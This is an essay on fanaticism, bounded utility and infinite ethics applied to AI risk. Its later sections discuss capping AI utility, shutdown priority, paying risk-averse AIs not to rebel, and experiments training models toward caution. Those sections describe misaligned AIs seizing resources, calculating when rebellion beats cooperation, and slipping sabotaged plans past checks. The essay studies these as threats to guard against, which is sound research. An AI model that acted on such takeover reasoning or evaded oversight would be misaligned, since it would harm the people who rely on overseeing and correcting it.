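The leverage penalty is based on Robin Hanson's reply to the mugger. If one person's choice decides the fate of N people, only about one person in N can be in that position. Before looking at any evidence, you should therefore put the chance that you are that person at no more than about 1/N. Multiplying N lives by 1/N gives one life, however large N is, so the mugger gains nothing by naming a bigger number. If he then shows you evidence that is a million times more likely if he is telling the truth than if he is lying, you should act as if about a million lives were at stake.

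In *Pascal's Muggle*, Yudkowsky describes a problem with this leverage penalty. Suppose the mugger promises to save 10^(10^100) lives, and you give his claim a probability lower than one in that number. He then snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears. You would still have to believe he is a fraud, because no evidence you could ever see would be strong enough to change your mind. Even so, Yudkowsky couldn't find a better starting point than this penalty combined with the usual one for complexity.

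The difficulty is less extreme for the numbers in the AI debate. Overcoming a penalty of one in 10^38 takes about as much evidence as correctly predicting 126 coin tosses in a row, while the mugger's number would require more than 10^100 tosses. The forum post *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* similarly notes that penalising large payoffs doesn't remove fanaticism entirely, since evidence may overturn the penalty.

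Such evidence is harder to identify. The most obvious candidate, that we live early, before anyone has settled other planets, doesn't show whether humanity has a vast future, because people would observe the same thing if it had none. Taken literally, the penalty would make us almost certain that nothing we do affects 10^38 people, before we had learned anything about rockets or computers, which is a strong conclusion to draw from counting people. The penalty is more convincing as a reason to distrust a stranger who claims special powers than as a forecast of humanity's future.

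### If every action has enormous consequences

The researcher Daniel Kokotajlo points out that paying the mugger isn't the only action with a tiny chance of a vast payoff. If you instead give your money to a charity that distributes mosquito nets, the nets might save a child who grows up to find a way into other dimensions and rescues as many people there as the mugger promised to. This story is ridiculous, but so is the mugger's, which also requires other dimensions, as well as a traveller whose success depends on your five dollars and who can't give you any proof. The size of his promise therefore doesn't show that paying him has the higher expected utility.

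Work on extinction risk does better in this comparison. A child saved from malaria might grow up to prevent human extinction, but people working on the problem directly are more likely to do so.

Kokotajlo doesn't think this settles everything. He argues that every ordinary action has the problem described in the previous section. As you include less likely consequences, their value grows faster than their probability shrinks, so the action's total expected value keeps swinging between very good and very bad. One reader replied that the strange consequences of a good action are probably good on balance. Kokotajlo agreed that the good and bad consequences may not be equal, but said the total would still keep swinging.

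If the problem affects every action, it isn't a special objection to work on AI. Kokotajlo says that such projects "shelter within the herd of ordinary behaviors", such as fastening a seatbelt, voting or building safer nuclear reactors. A rule that rejects these projects but still recommends wearing a seatbelt is hard to find. A driver who applied Buffon's threshold, for instance, wouldn't fasten a seatbelt on any single trip. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's Mugging* also compares such work to voting, which people don't usually call a Pascal's mugging.

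The comparison has limits, because we have good records of car crashes and elections but no record of AI causing human extinction. A small probability based on millions of car journeys deserves more trust than one obtained by multiplying several guesses.

### Building and waiting both claim the prize

Christiano suggests that an agent whose utility is large but bounded would behave fairly normally. It should "maximize option value, figure out what's going on, stay sane", because this is a reasonable way to make the best outcomes more likely. If a flourishing future would give the agent most of its maximum possible utility, it has little reason to pursue larger payoffs and should focus on making that future more likely.

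In the earlier example, this agent would wait, since waiting gives an 88% chance of a flourishing future, compared with 80% for building now. Waiting also usually keeps more options open, because people can still build an AI later but can't undo losing control of one. But waiting also loses options if a less careful developer builds first or another catastrophe strikes.

A fanatic would wait too, because the size of the payoff doesn't change whether building now or waiting ranks higher. If 10^38 lives are at stake, that is as good a reason to wait as to build. The size of the payoff is a reason against never building, if never building makes the payoff less likely, and against letting smaller benefits decide.

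Supporters of building might reply that the payoff shrinks during the wait, but on the earlier figures a 30-year delay barely reduces it. They could also suggest a tiny chance that starting early leads to an unimaginably larger payoff. But supporters of waiting can suggest that 30 more years of research will reveal how to reach it, and we can't judge which possibility is more likely from the size of the payoff.

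## Can payoffs this large be measured?

The comparisons so far have assigned numbers to futures nobody has seen, such as 10^38 happy minds or a millionfold rise in consumption. Such numbers can go wrong in three ways. People's everyday choices may not reveal how much they value extreme outcomes. Brains and computers may be unable to represent the values involved. And two infinite totals may not be comparable, meaning that neither is larger and they aren't equal.

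### What ordinary choices reveal

Economists infer utility from choices such as how much extra pay people want for dangerous work. Jones used a figure of this kind, which values a year of life at six years' consumption, to fix the three curves used earlier: 6 + ln c, 7 − 1/c and 6.5 − 1/(2c²), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's. At c = 1 all three have a height of 6 and a slope of 1, so they give the same answer for any small trade between money and the risk of death. As consumption grows without limit, the first curve also rises without limit, while the second approaches 7 and the third approaches 6.5.

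The curves do bend differently, so gambles over ordinary sums could help to tell them apart. To avoid an even chance of gaining or losing a tenth of their consumption, someone with the log curve would give up about 0.5% of it, compared with about 1% if γ is 2 and 1.5% if γ is 3.

But even perfect data would cover only the range of consumption that people have experienced. Suppose 7 − 1/c predicted every choice up to 100 times today's consumption. The person's utility function could still be

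u(c) = 7 − 1/c up to c = 100, and 6.99 + 0.01 × ln(c/100) after that

The two pieces meet at the same height and slope, so no choice involving less than 100 times today's consumption would show where they join. Yet this function has no upper bound, and it passes 7 at about 272 times today's consumption. Conversely, a function could follow the log curve up to c = 100 and then switch to 11.6 − 100/c, which never reaches 11.6.

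In the earlier calculation, an immediate jump to infinite consumption justified up to a 14% risk of extinction when γ was 2, and any risk short of certainty under log utility. With the new tails, the person whose utility seemed to have a ceiling should accept any risk short of certainty, and the person who seemed to have log utility should refuse any risk above 48%. We can't narrow these limits much by assuming only that extra consumption never hurts and never becomes more valuable as people get richer. If we know that utility is 7 − 1/c up to 100 times today's consumption, utility at a million times today's consumption could be anything from 6.99 to about 107, so the highest justified risk could be anywhere from 14% to 94%.

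So the ceiling is a modelling choice. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the same CRRA family as Jones and favours the case with a ceiling. It also assumes that utility is positive only above a subsistence level, so the acceptable risk depends on how far above that level people already are. If γ is 2, someone consuming seven times the subsistence level already has six-sevenths of the maximum utility, so infinite consumption justifies a risk of up to 1/7. At 20 times the subsistence level, the limit is 1/20.

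Neuroscience might offer separate evidence of a ceiling. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) describes the argument that neurons can fire only so fast, so subjective value must eventually stop rising. People also seem to become numb to very large death tolls. A critic cited in the paper replies that any particular limit is subjective and would differ from person to person. The limit on firing probably restricts how good a moment can feel to one human brain, but it doesn't restrict how many brains there are or how long they last. Numbness to a death toll looks more like a failure of imagination than a judgment that additional deaths matter less.

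### Comparing people with digital minds

Most of the value in the largest estimates comes from digital minds, whose welfare is even harder to measure than that of humans. Because utility has no natural unit, we can't tell from a mind's choices whether its welfare should count a thousand times as much as another's. With other people, we get around this by assuming that similar brains feel similar things, but that assumption is much weaker for software.

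Even counting digital minds is difficult. Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, gives the example of one AI model, running on one cluster of chips, that powers a hundred virtual friends. Shiller would count a hundred minds, because users meet a hundred, but someone looking at the hardware might count one. Counting computations avoids this question, but we would then need to know how much a given number of computations is worth.

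Shiller also scores systems from 1 to 3 on each of five traits, such as having consistent goals or being able to learn, and weights each system by the square of its total score. A system that scores 10 therefore counts about twice as much as one that scores 7, instead of about 1.4 times as much without squaring. Shiller squares the totals, reasoning that the traits reinforce one another. This is plausible, but no measurement supports using a square instead of a cube. The scores also measure only how much a system resembles a mind, and Shiller deliberately leaves open whether it can feel anything.

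On these definitions, there could be billions of digital minds by 2050, though the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. The median forecast depends mainly on AI companions and assistants. The expected number depends mostly on unlikely scenarios with huge populations, such as simulations, which are also the scenarios we know least about.

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked experts how soon the combined welfare capacity of digital minds would match that of a thousand humans, or a trillion. Some participants thought goals and preferences could be enough for welfare, while others thought welfare requires subjective experience because only experiences can be good or bad in themselves. If 10^38 digital minds had strong desires but felt nothing, the first view could count all of them and the second would count none.

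### Can a finite brain hold an infinite value?

Sandberg and Manheim argue that value means nothing outside comparisons and choices. To choose between options, a brain or computer must represent their values, and with n bits of memory it can distinguish at most 2^n of them. The 256 settings of eight bits could represent the whole numbers from 0 to 255 or the powers of ten from 1 to 10^255, but the second scale can't distinguish 2 from 3. Any physical memory is finite, so an agent can use only finitely many values.

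Sandberg and Manheim show that, in a finite universe, finite numbers can express even the view that some goods are infinitely better than others. Many people would say, for example, that no number of bananas could make up for losing a life. Suppose there are three goods and at most nine of each. Any amount of A beats any amount of B and C, and any amount of B beats any amount of C. Let each C be worth 1, each B 10 and each A 100. Three As and nine Cs are then worth 309, and the better of any two bundles is always the one with the higher total.

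If there are at most M of each good, assigning values of 1 to C, M + 1 to B and (M + 1)² to the highest good makes one unit of a higher good worth more than all the lower goods combined. The paper gives the last value as M² + 1, which is too low. When M = 9, that is 82, but nine Bs and nine Cs are worth 99. The Milky Way has enough mass for about 2 × 10^43 bananas, so a life worth slightly more than that many bananas outranks any pile the galaxy could hold.

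Probabilities make this harder. With the values above, an agent would take one B for certain over a 1% chance of an A, but someone who thought A infinitely better would take the chance. Finite values can match that preference only if probabilities can't be arbitrarily small. If the smallest probability that counts is 1 in 1,000, we can value A at 100,000, so that even the smallest chance of an A is worth 100, more than all the Bs and Cs together.

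Sandberg and Manheim's rule of ignoring outcomes that no evidence could confirm sets such a minimum. To defend it, they imagine Robert, who gives up $1 for a 10^−100 chance of $100 billion. His choice implies that he values $100 billion at least 10^100 times as much as $1. If he wins, his bank statement will show the money, but banks make mistakes and people forge documents. His friends and the newspapers will also confirm it. Sandberg and Manheim suggest that all this evidence might favour his having won by 10^50 to 1. Because the chance was 10^−100 to begin with, Robert should still think the chance that he has won is only about 10^−50. He could have worked this out in advance, and they find it absurd to give up a dollar for something he could never believe had happened.

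Despite Robert's example, people can believe that a 10^−100 event has happened. If you toss a coin 333 times, the exact sequence you get had a probability of about 10^−100, and you can reasonably trust your record of it. Robert's case is different because fraud or delusion would produce the same evidence as a real win, and both are far more likely. Sandberg and Manheim's minimum is also far too low to rule out his gamble.

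There are two further objections. *Pascal's Muggle* argues that someone whom no evidence could persuade has started with the wrong probability, which is a reason to change it rather than ignore the prize. Also, people care about many outcomes they will never learn about, such as how their children's lives go after they die.

A limit on representing value also may not be a limit on value itself, just as a thermometer that stops at 50 degrees doesn't prevent hotter weather. Sandberg and Manheim consider the possibility that value belongs to things themselves. They reply that anyone acting on that value must still compare values, which requires a finite representation or computation. This limits how many distinctions an agent can act on, but the things it compares could still have infinite value. The rule "more happy days are better" takes only a few words, and an agent following it will prefer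 an endless happy life to any finite one without storing an infinite number. The case for finite value therefore rests mainly on the finite amount of matter and energy within our reach.

### When infinite totals conflict

If the universe contains infinitely many happy and unhappy people, its total value is undefined whatever we do. If only the total matters, then causing a famine is no worse than ending world hunger. Bostrom calls this consequence "infinitarian paralysis" in *Infinite Ethics*.

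The natural solution is to compare people one by one. If everyone is better off under one option, that option is better. It also seems fair that exchanging who gets what should make no difference. In a finite world these two principles fit together, but in an infinite world they can conflict. Suppose people have numbers that run on forever in both directions, and two AI projects would give them these levels of welfare:

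| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
| Project B | … | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | … |

Everyone is one unit better off under B, so B is better. But each project leaves exactly one person at every level, so the projects differ only in who is at which level. If we treat people alike, the two are equally good. The same conflict arises if welfare has a ceiling and a floor, as long as each person's level is a little higher than the previous person's.

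Tarsney and Wilkinson (2022), in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, list this among four impossibility results. Another, which goes back to James Cain, concerns people and times. Suppose a project creates infinitely many immortal digital minds, and mind number n is happy for n days and then miserable forever. The project looks very good if we evaluate it day by day, because on any given day infinitely many minds are happy and only finitely many are miserable. But it looks very bad if we evaluate it mind by mind, because every mind has a finite period of happiness followed by endless misery.

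Most theorists keep the principle about helping everyone and weaken the one about fairness. For fairness, Goodman and Lederman (2024), in *Maximal Social Welfare Relations on Infinite Populations Satisfying Permutation Invariance*, require only that relabelling people in the same way in both worlds leaves the ranking unchanged. They also require that a world is better if it helps someone and harms nobody. Even with the weaker fairness principle, we can't rank every pair of worlds.

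Suppose project C makes one infinite group of people happy, project D makes a separate infinite group happy, and each leaves everyone else neutral. If C were better than D, swapping the two groups' labels would show that D was also better than C. So C can't be better, and for the same reason it can't be worse.

If C and D were equally good, then making one of C's happy people neutral would give a project that is worse than C, and so should also be worse than D. But the changed project still makes infinitely many people happy, so we can swap their labels with those of D's group, which shows that it is also better than D. This is a contradiction, so C and D are not equally good and have no ranking at all.

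Even in an infinite universe, one AI project can be worth more than another if the projects affect only finitely many lives. Tarsney and Wilkinson add up the differences for the people affected and ignore everyone else. If three people get 0, 1 and 1 under one project and 1, 0 and 0 under another, the first project is better by one unit, however many other people exist. Under known physics, we can influence only a finite region, so the earlier comparisons still hold.

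The difficulty returns if AI could affect infinitely many lives. Raising the chance of an endless happy population from 50% to 51% is clearly an improvement. But suppose designers can give a future civilisation one of two sets of values. The first leads to welfare levels of 3, 4, 3, 4 and so on. The second gives more weight to individuals with greater cognitive capacities and leads to 2, 6, 2, 6 and so on. In the second future, half the people are 1 unit worse off than in the first, and the other half are 2 units better off.

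If we match each loser with one gainer, every pair has a net gain of 1 unit. But because there are infinitely many of both, we can also include everyone by matching three losers with each gainer, which gives every group a net loss of 1 unit. Which project ranks higher therefore depends on the order in which we add the gains and losses. Goodman and Lederman prove that if there are finitely many welfare levels and one further condition holds, no ranking that meets their requirements can settle such cases.

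One way to decide is to consider people's locations. Wilkinson's *Aggregation in an infinite, relativistic universe* examines a method that compares total welfare within larger and larger regions of space and time. If gainers and losers are evenly mixed, the unequal future ranks higher because its average is 4, compared with 3.5 for the other. However, under relativity, observers moving at different speeds disagree about the timing of distant events, so they draw different regions and may rank the projects differently. Wilkinson argues that tools from physics can fix this.

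### Ord's infinite numbers

In *Evaluating the Infinite*, Ord blames many of these problems on having only one positive infinite value, ∞. He instead uses hyperreal numbers, which include infinitely large and infinitely small numbers as well as the ordinary ones, and follow the usual rules of arithmetic.

Ord values an endless future by looking at its running totals. One unit of value a year gives totals of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and he calls the infinite number this sequence represents ω. Two units a year give 2ω. If the first year is worth nothing and each later year is worth one unit, the total is ω − 1. An 88% chance of ω is worth 0.88ω, which is more than the 0.8ω from an 80% chance, whereas with ∞ both chances had the same expected utility.

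Ord adds up the expected value of the St Petersburg gamble in order of prize size. Each power of two adds one unit, so the total is 9 for prizes up to 1,000. The full gamble is worth ⌊log₂ ω⌋, the base-2 logarithm of ω rounded down, which is infinite but smaller than any ordinary fraction of ω. Dyson's hibernating civilisation, whose happy moments become increasingly rare, may similarly be worth only about log ω, "quite an impoverished infinity".

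The value of the St Petersburg gamble depends on how we do the sum. Adding flip by flip gives 1 + 1 + 1 + …, which is ω. Ord recognises this problem and suggests that adding by probability may work better.

The method also violates the continuity axiom, which requires some chance of ω to be exactly as good as a St Petersburg ticket. Even a one-in-a-trillion chance of ω is better than the ticket, and a zero chance is worse, so no ordinary probability makes the two equally good. Ord would either drop the axiom or allow infinitely small probabilities.

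In *Surreal Decisions*, Chen and Rubio (2020) use John Conway's surreal numbers, another system that includes infinite values, and allow infinitely small probabilities. They prove a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem for these numbers, but only for finitely many states. Their theory can handle Pascal's wager, but not yet the St Petersburg gamble.

Some sums have no definite value on Ord's method. The running totals of 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … are 1, −1, 2, −2, 3, −3 and so on. To turn them into one hyperreal number, we must decide whether the odd or the even positions count. The total is infinitely good if the odd ones count and infinitely bad if the even ones do. Mathematicians can prove that there are consistent ways to make all such decisions, but nobody can write one out in full. A future of ever larger triumphs and disasters could have this form, and Ord would say it is indeterminate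 whether such a future is good.

Infinite space is harder to value than infinite time, because Ord has to start adding somewhere and space has no natural centre. Under his theory, a St Petersburg ticket is also worth more than any prize it can pay, so its owner is certain to be disappointed, as Lin was. The theory is still fanatical, because any ordinary chance of ω is worth more than every finite good. Ord's best guess is that we should limit how much morality demands of us instead of changing these valuations.

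Ord's method does change one earlier conclusion. When an endless future was valued at ∞, a 30-year delay in building AI didn't reduce that value. With his numbers, the delay subtracts 30 units if each year is worth one. Waiting is then worth 0.88(ω − 30), which is still better than 0.8ω for building now. But if the value of each year grew by 2% forever, which known physics doesn't seem to allow, a 30-year delay would leave the future only 55% as valuable. Waiting would then be worth about 0.49 of the full amount, compared with 0.8 for building now.

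## Should designers cap what an AI values, and can they?

Designers who would accept a large risk for a vast payoff might still not want their AI to do so. Early work on AI safety usually imagined that designers would write a utility function for an AI to maximise. Companies now train AIs without anyone writing down such a function, so designers must also ask whether training can cap what an AI values.

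### A ceiling in a written utility function

Suppose designers build an AI to run a paperclip factory and give it one unit of utility for every paperclip. It has enough steel to make a trillion. It also assigns a probability of one in 10^20 to a strange theory of physics under which an experiment using all the steel would produce 10^40 paperclips. The experiment has an expected utility of 10^20, a hundred million times that of running the factory normally, so the AI uses up its steel on the experiment and almost certainly makes no paperclips. A stranger theory with a larger payoff could lead it to choose a different experiment instead. By de Blanc's theorems, even an ideal reasoner would never arrive at a finite expected utility for any option.

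A ceiling on utility prevents this. If n paperclips have a utility of n/(n + 10^12), which is always below 1, a trillion made for certain have a utility of 0.5, while the experiment has an expected utility below 10^−20, however many paperclips the theory predicts.

But a ceiling on utility doesn't stop an AI from gathering resources, as Bostrom explained in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose an AI's utility is 1 if at least a million paperclips exist and 0 otherwise, and it has made a million and is 99.9999% sure that it has succeeded. It might become slightly surer by counting them again, installing better cameras, making a few million spares, building a larger computer to check its own reasoning for errors, or gaining power over anyone who might melt the paperclips down. The ceiling leaves the AI little to gain, but it has no reason to forgo even a one-in-a-trillion gain, because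 its utility function places no value on leaving the rest of the Earth alone.

Designers could penalize the AI for the resources it uses. Suppose it gains one unit of utility for making a million paperclips, which weigh about a tonne, and loses a billionth of a unit for each tonne of material it uses. It will then use at most 1,000 tonnes to remove the last one-in-a-million doubt that it has succeeded. This works only if the designers have thought of everything the AI might use up or damage, since whatever they leave out carries no penalty. They could also tell the AI to stop once it is 99% sure of success. That permits a modest plan but doesn't require one, because a plan that takes over the planet would also meet the 99% threshold.

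A ceiling can also make an AI pass up value. Suppose its designers expect it to reach only the Milky Way, with room for 10^36 digital minds, and program it to value n minds at n/(n + 10^34). Filling the galaxy gives 99% of the maximum. If the AI discovers that it could fill the whole affectable universe with 10^48 minds, at a 2% risk of losing everything, it won't try, because it has only 1% left to gain. Designers who count every mind equally would have wanted it to take the risk.

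Designers could instead base utility on the share of reachable resources that the AI puts to good use. The amount it aims to use would then grow with its estimate of how much it can reach. But if using half the resources gives half the maximum utility, the AI would prefer a 51% chance of using all of them to a guaranteed half.

Setting the cap too low seems safer than setting it too high, as long as designers can still change the AI. A cap that is too high could lead the AI to take a gamble that they can't undo if it goes wrong. If the cap is too low, they can raise it later, and by the earlier figures a delay of decades would lose very little of a vast future.

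Designers could also put one goal above all others. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) consider an AI that should shut down when told to. If the AI adds the utility of obeying to the utility of its task, a valuable enough task outweighs obedience. They therefore give obedience absolute priority, so the AI considers its task only when choosing between equally obedient options.

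A ceiling achieves part of this with ordinary numbers. If the task can never be worth more than 1 and obeying is worth 1,000, the AI will give up the whole task to raise its chance of obeying by more than one in a thousand. Giving obedience absolute priority brings back a version of Bostrom's problem, because the AI would put anything that makes obedience slightly more certain, such as posting an army around the off switch, before all useful work.

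### Do today's models have utility functions?

A company first trains a language model to predict text, then adjusts it by rewarding some answers over others. The rewards shape the model's behaviour, but the finished model isn't necessarily trying to obtain them. In decision theory, an agent has a utility function if its choices fit one, even if nobody wrote it. We can therefore look for a utility function in a model by testing how consistently it chooses.

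Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, had models choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens in a game and a sure amount between 5 and 15 tokens. They asked each question 50 times to find each model's certainty equivalent, the sure amount at which it switched from the gamble. A risk-neutral agent cares only about the average payoff, so its certainty equivalent is 10 tokens.

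Among OpenAI's full-size models, the certainty equivalent rose from 7.57 tokens for GPT-4.1 to 9.29 for GPT-5.1 and 9.49 for GPT-5.6, which Mikaelson and colleagues count as risk-neutral. Newer models also gave steadier answers. Changing the order of the options made no difference for GPT-5.6 Sol, Grok 4.6 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The researchers attribute both trends to newer models calculating each option's average payoff and choosing the option with the higher one.

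Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more cautious, and its certainty equivalent changed by almost 1.5 tokens depending on whether it saw all the sure amounts together or one at a time. Its answers to identical questions also varied about ten times as much as those of the next most variable model. (The paper's text calls Opus 5 the more stable model, but the paper's figures show the opposite.) Claude Opus 5.5 was even more cautious and often refused to choose.

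So on small bets, some models behave as if their utility were linear. This doesn't show that they have a coherent utility function over everything they might do, and Mikaelson and colleagues don't try to establish that. All the bets had even odds, and a model that calculates averages when given a puzzle may act differently when managing a real budget.

Small bets also reveal little about whether an AI's utility has a ceiling. An AI with the utility function 1 − e^(−0.01x), where x is in dollars, would prefer a certain $500 to a coin toss for the universe. Yet it values a coin toss for $20 at $9.50, so if a token were worth a dollar, this test could hardly distinguish it from GPT-5.6.

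Ordinary training already affects how models treat risk. *AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 models and found that training them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. A 10% rise in a model's ethics score went with a 2% to 8% fall in its appetite for risk. The newest models may be closer to risk-neutral because they calculate more, but the example of Opus 5 suggests that greater ability doesn't always bring a model closer to risk neutrality.

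### Paying an AI not to rebel

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), by Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, proposes training AIs to treat money, computing power and other resources as having diminishing value. This is meant as a safeguard in case an AI turns out to be misaligned, meaning it has goals its designers didn't intend.

Suppose a misaligned AI wants paperclips, values each one equally and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. To make a deal with it not to try, developers must offer it more than half the universe. The AI might not believe such an offer, and honoring it would be a disaster anyway. If extra resources soon stop mattering to the AI, a small offer can be enough.

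Thornley and MacAskill recommend constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), with the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay. The ceiling is 1, and α sets how quickly utility approaches it. Their main example uses α = 0.01 per dollar. An AI with $100 then has a utility of 0.63, and with $500 it has 0.993.

A half-chance of $100 has an expected utility of 0.5 × 0.632 = 0.316. To find the sure sum that is equally good, we solve

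1 − e^(−0.01w) = 0.316, so w = −100 × ln(0.684) ≈ $38

Unlimited resources have a utility of 1, so a 50% chance of getting them is worth the same as a guaranteed −100 × ln(0.5), or about $69. The table gives the equivalent guaranteed amount for other odds.

| Chance of winning | Prize of $100 | Unlimited resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.63 | $1.01 |
| 10% | $6.53 | $10.54 |
| 50% | $38 | $69 |
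| 90% | $84 | $230 |
| 99% | $98 | $461 |

Now let the AI choose between rebelling, with a 50% chance of unlimited resources, and cooperating for a payment of x dollars. It thinks there is only a 51% chance that people will keep their promise to pay. If it gets nothing when a rebellion fails or people break their promise, it cooperates when

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5

which requires x to be about $394. If the AI discounts future income at 10% a year, that is the same as a wage of about 10 cents a day. With 90% confidence in being paid, it would settle for about $81 in total.

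An AI must think payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, or no sum will be large enough. An AI that is 60% sure of winning and 55% sure of being paid will rebel even if people offer it the galaxy. Trust therefore matters much more than the size of the payment. Developers control almost everything an AI sees, and researchers often test AIs with fake offers, so an AI has good reason to doubt a real one. Thornley and MacAskill suggest that companies actually pay their AIs, publish their commitments and keep one channel free of fake offers. Small payments help because a company can build a long record of making them.

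The best value of α is a compromise. If it is too high, the AI will steal even small sums. With α = 0.01, it prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of stealing $10, but with α = 1 it would steal the $10, because $10 already gives it nearly all the utility it can have. If α is 10,000 times lower than in the main example, the AI is almost risk-neutral about $1,000, and the necessary payment rises to $3.94 million. That is about $1,000 a day, which might still be cheap for the work of a very capable AI.

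### Why they favour CARA

One reason to cap an AI's utility is that under an unbounded function, such as log utility, some prize would always be large enough to make the AI rebel, however unlikely it was to succeed and however much people paid it to cooperate.

CRRA functions with γ above 1 also have a ceiling, but an agent with one takes more risks as it gets richer. For example, an agent with utility −1/w (CRRA with γ = 2) and $100 prefers a sure $40 to a coin toss that pays $100 or nothing. With $1,000, it prefers the coin toss. Such an AI might cooperate for years and rebel once it had saved enough. Under CARA, the AI's ranking of the options doesn't change with its wealth, because adding b dollars multiplies e^(−αw) by the same factor, e^(−αb), in every outcome.

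Constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) also makes training simpler. The trainer can reward the right choice between two gambles without knowing how rich the AI thinks it is, or whether it counts money paid to its copies as its own. Risk neutrality is the only other attitude to risk with this property.

Thornley and MacAskill also expect an AI with CARA to keep it after reflecting on its own values. A CARA agent satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, which protects it against the usual money pumps. It also resists the argument that risks even out over many choices, because it values a hundred identical, independent gambles at exactly a hundred times as much as one. It values a hundred coin tosses for $100 each at $3,800 in total, so it would rather have $3,900 for certain, although the tosses would pay more than that about 98% of the time. The same holds if a hundred copies of the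 AI each face one toss, which matters because companies run many copies of the same software at once.

Most people would find that choice foolish, and Thornley and MacAskill agree that these preferences seem unwise. They argue only that the preferences are consistent, so an AI has no contradiction to find and fix. The AI might still abandon these preferences, since people often change their values without finding a contradiction in them.

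### Does caution learned at small stakes carry over?

Developers can't train an AI by offering it a real chance to take over the world. They can train it only on small gambles and hope that its caution extends to enormous ones.

As with people, even perfect choices on small gambles would not settle how an AI values larger sums, but researchers can at least test how a given model extends its choices to them. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on gambles with prizes of up to $100. They then tested it on hypothetical choices between cooperating for a smaller, likelier reward and taking a riskier option with a far larger prize, up to 98 orders of magnitude beyond those in training.

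Before training, the model chose to cooperate about 2% of the time. The rate afterwards depended on the method:

- Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked answers, raised it to around 70%.
- Tie training, which adds questions where two or more options are equally good, also reached around 70%.
- Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, reached 52%.
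- Activation steering, which adds a fixed signal to the model's internal activity as it runs, reached 39%.

Some of the caution clearly carried over. But guessing would score 50% on a question with two options, so the DPO result may show that the model stopped preferring the gamble without learning to avoid it. Even with the best methods, the model chose the risky option about three times in ten. Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in four other models, and they conclude that the method isn't yet consistent enough to serve as a safeguard.

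In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) described the kind of agent they wanted in 12 versions of a "constitution", with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid" along with the CARA formula. For each model, the teacher was a copy with the constitution in its instructions, and the student was a copy without it. The student answered 960 open-ended prompts about decisions under uncertainty and was trained to favor answers the teacher was likely to give.

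They trained four newer open models this way and compared them with versions trained on Zhang and colleagues' small gambles. The table shows the share of cautious choices at astronomical stakes. The last column shows results for the constitution that did best across medium, high and astronomical stakes.

| Model | Before training | Worked answers | Tie training | DPO | Best constitution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
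| Qwen3.5-9B | 40.5% | 68.5% | 46.4% | 40.5% | 44.0% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 4.0% | 63.3% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 5.6% | 11.5% | 12.0% | 38.5% | 31.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.5% | 33.5% | 86.5% | 3.5% | 96.5% |

The Gemma models learned the character well and the Qwen models mostly didn't, although all four behaved cautiously when the constitution was in their instructions. The 96.5% is the most striking result, but it doesn't show that caution carries over from small stakes to large ones, because the open-ended prompts ranged from trivial stakes to enormous ones and the constitution states a formula that applies to any sum.

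The columns for worked answers, tie training and DPO are a better test of that, because those versions were trained only on small gambles. With tie training, Gemma-4-31B made the cautious choice 90% of the time at medium stakes and 86.5% at astronomical ones, so its caution carried over almost completely. With ordinary worked answers, its rate fell from 59% to 33.5%. Qwen3.8-27B hardly became cautious at any stakes after either kind of training. Caution learned on small gambles can extend to enormous ones, but nobody can yet predict when it will.

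Some of this caution was excessive. In another test, where a CARA agent would choose the bolder option, Gemma-4-31B's score fell from 82% to 61.5% under its best constitution. An AI that makes this mistake behaves like the petty thief in the earlier example.

The caution also spread unevenly to other goods. The same model's share of cautious choices rose from 23% to 81% when the prize was computing time and from 21% to 26% when it was a user's money, but stayed at 15% when it was lives saved. The small rise for users' money may not be a failure, since under the constitution the model should follow users' own attitudes to risk when it handles their money.

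Character training left general knowledge almost unchanged, but all four models became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards. This could make deals harder. If an AI must wait five years for its pay, the $394 offer has to grow to about $633 if the AI discounts the future at 10% a year, and to about $3,000 at 50%. That is still a small sum, but an AI that cares mainly about the present also has more reason to take what it can now.

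In all these tests, models with at most 31 billion parameters answered questions about imaginary money, and none had a real opportunity to seize anything.

### Work that people can't check

Thornley and MacAskill argue that an AI that barely cares about extra money would not necessarily work less hard as it gets richer, because a utility function describes only choices between gambles. People often work less when they are rich because they dislike effort, and developers may be able to build AIs without that dislike.

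A cautious AI can also take risks on someone else's behalf if its pay rises steeply enough with the results. Suppose a company wants its AI to be risk-neutral about profits of up to $1 million. It could pay the AI about $60 for a profit of $500,000 and $230 for a profit of $1 million. These payments give the AI utilities of 0.45 and 0.9, so it values a certain profit of $500,000 as much as a 50% chance of $1 million. Hedge funds adjust traders' bonuses for the same reason.

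This depends on whether the company can measure the result, and AI safety research is often hard to judge. A misaligned AI might submit a plan that looks sound but would help it take over later. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying years afterwards, when people understand the work better, or closely checking random parts of it. Another AI could also criticise the work. All these methods deter a risk-averse AI more than a risk-neutral one, because the risk-averse AI has little to gain from a takeover that might fail.

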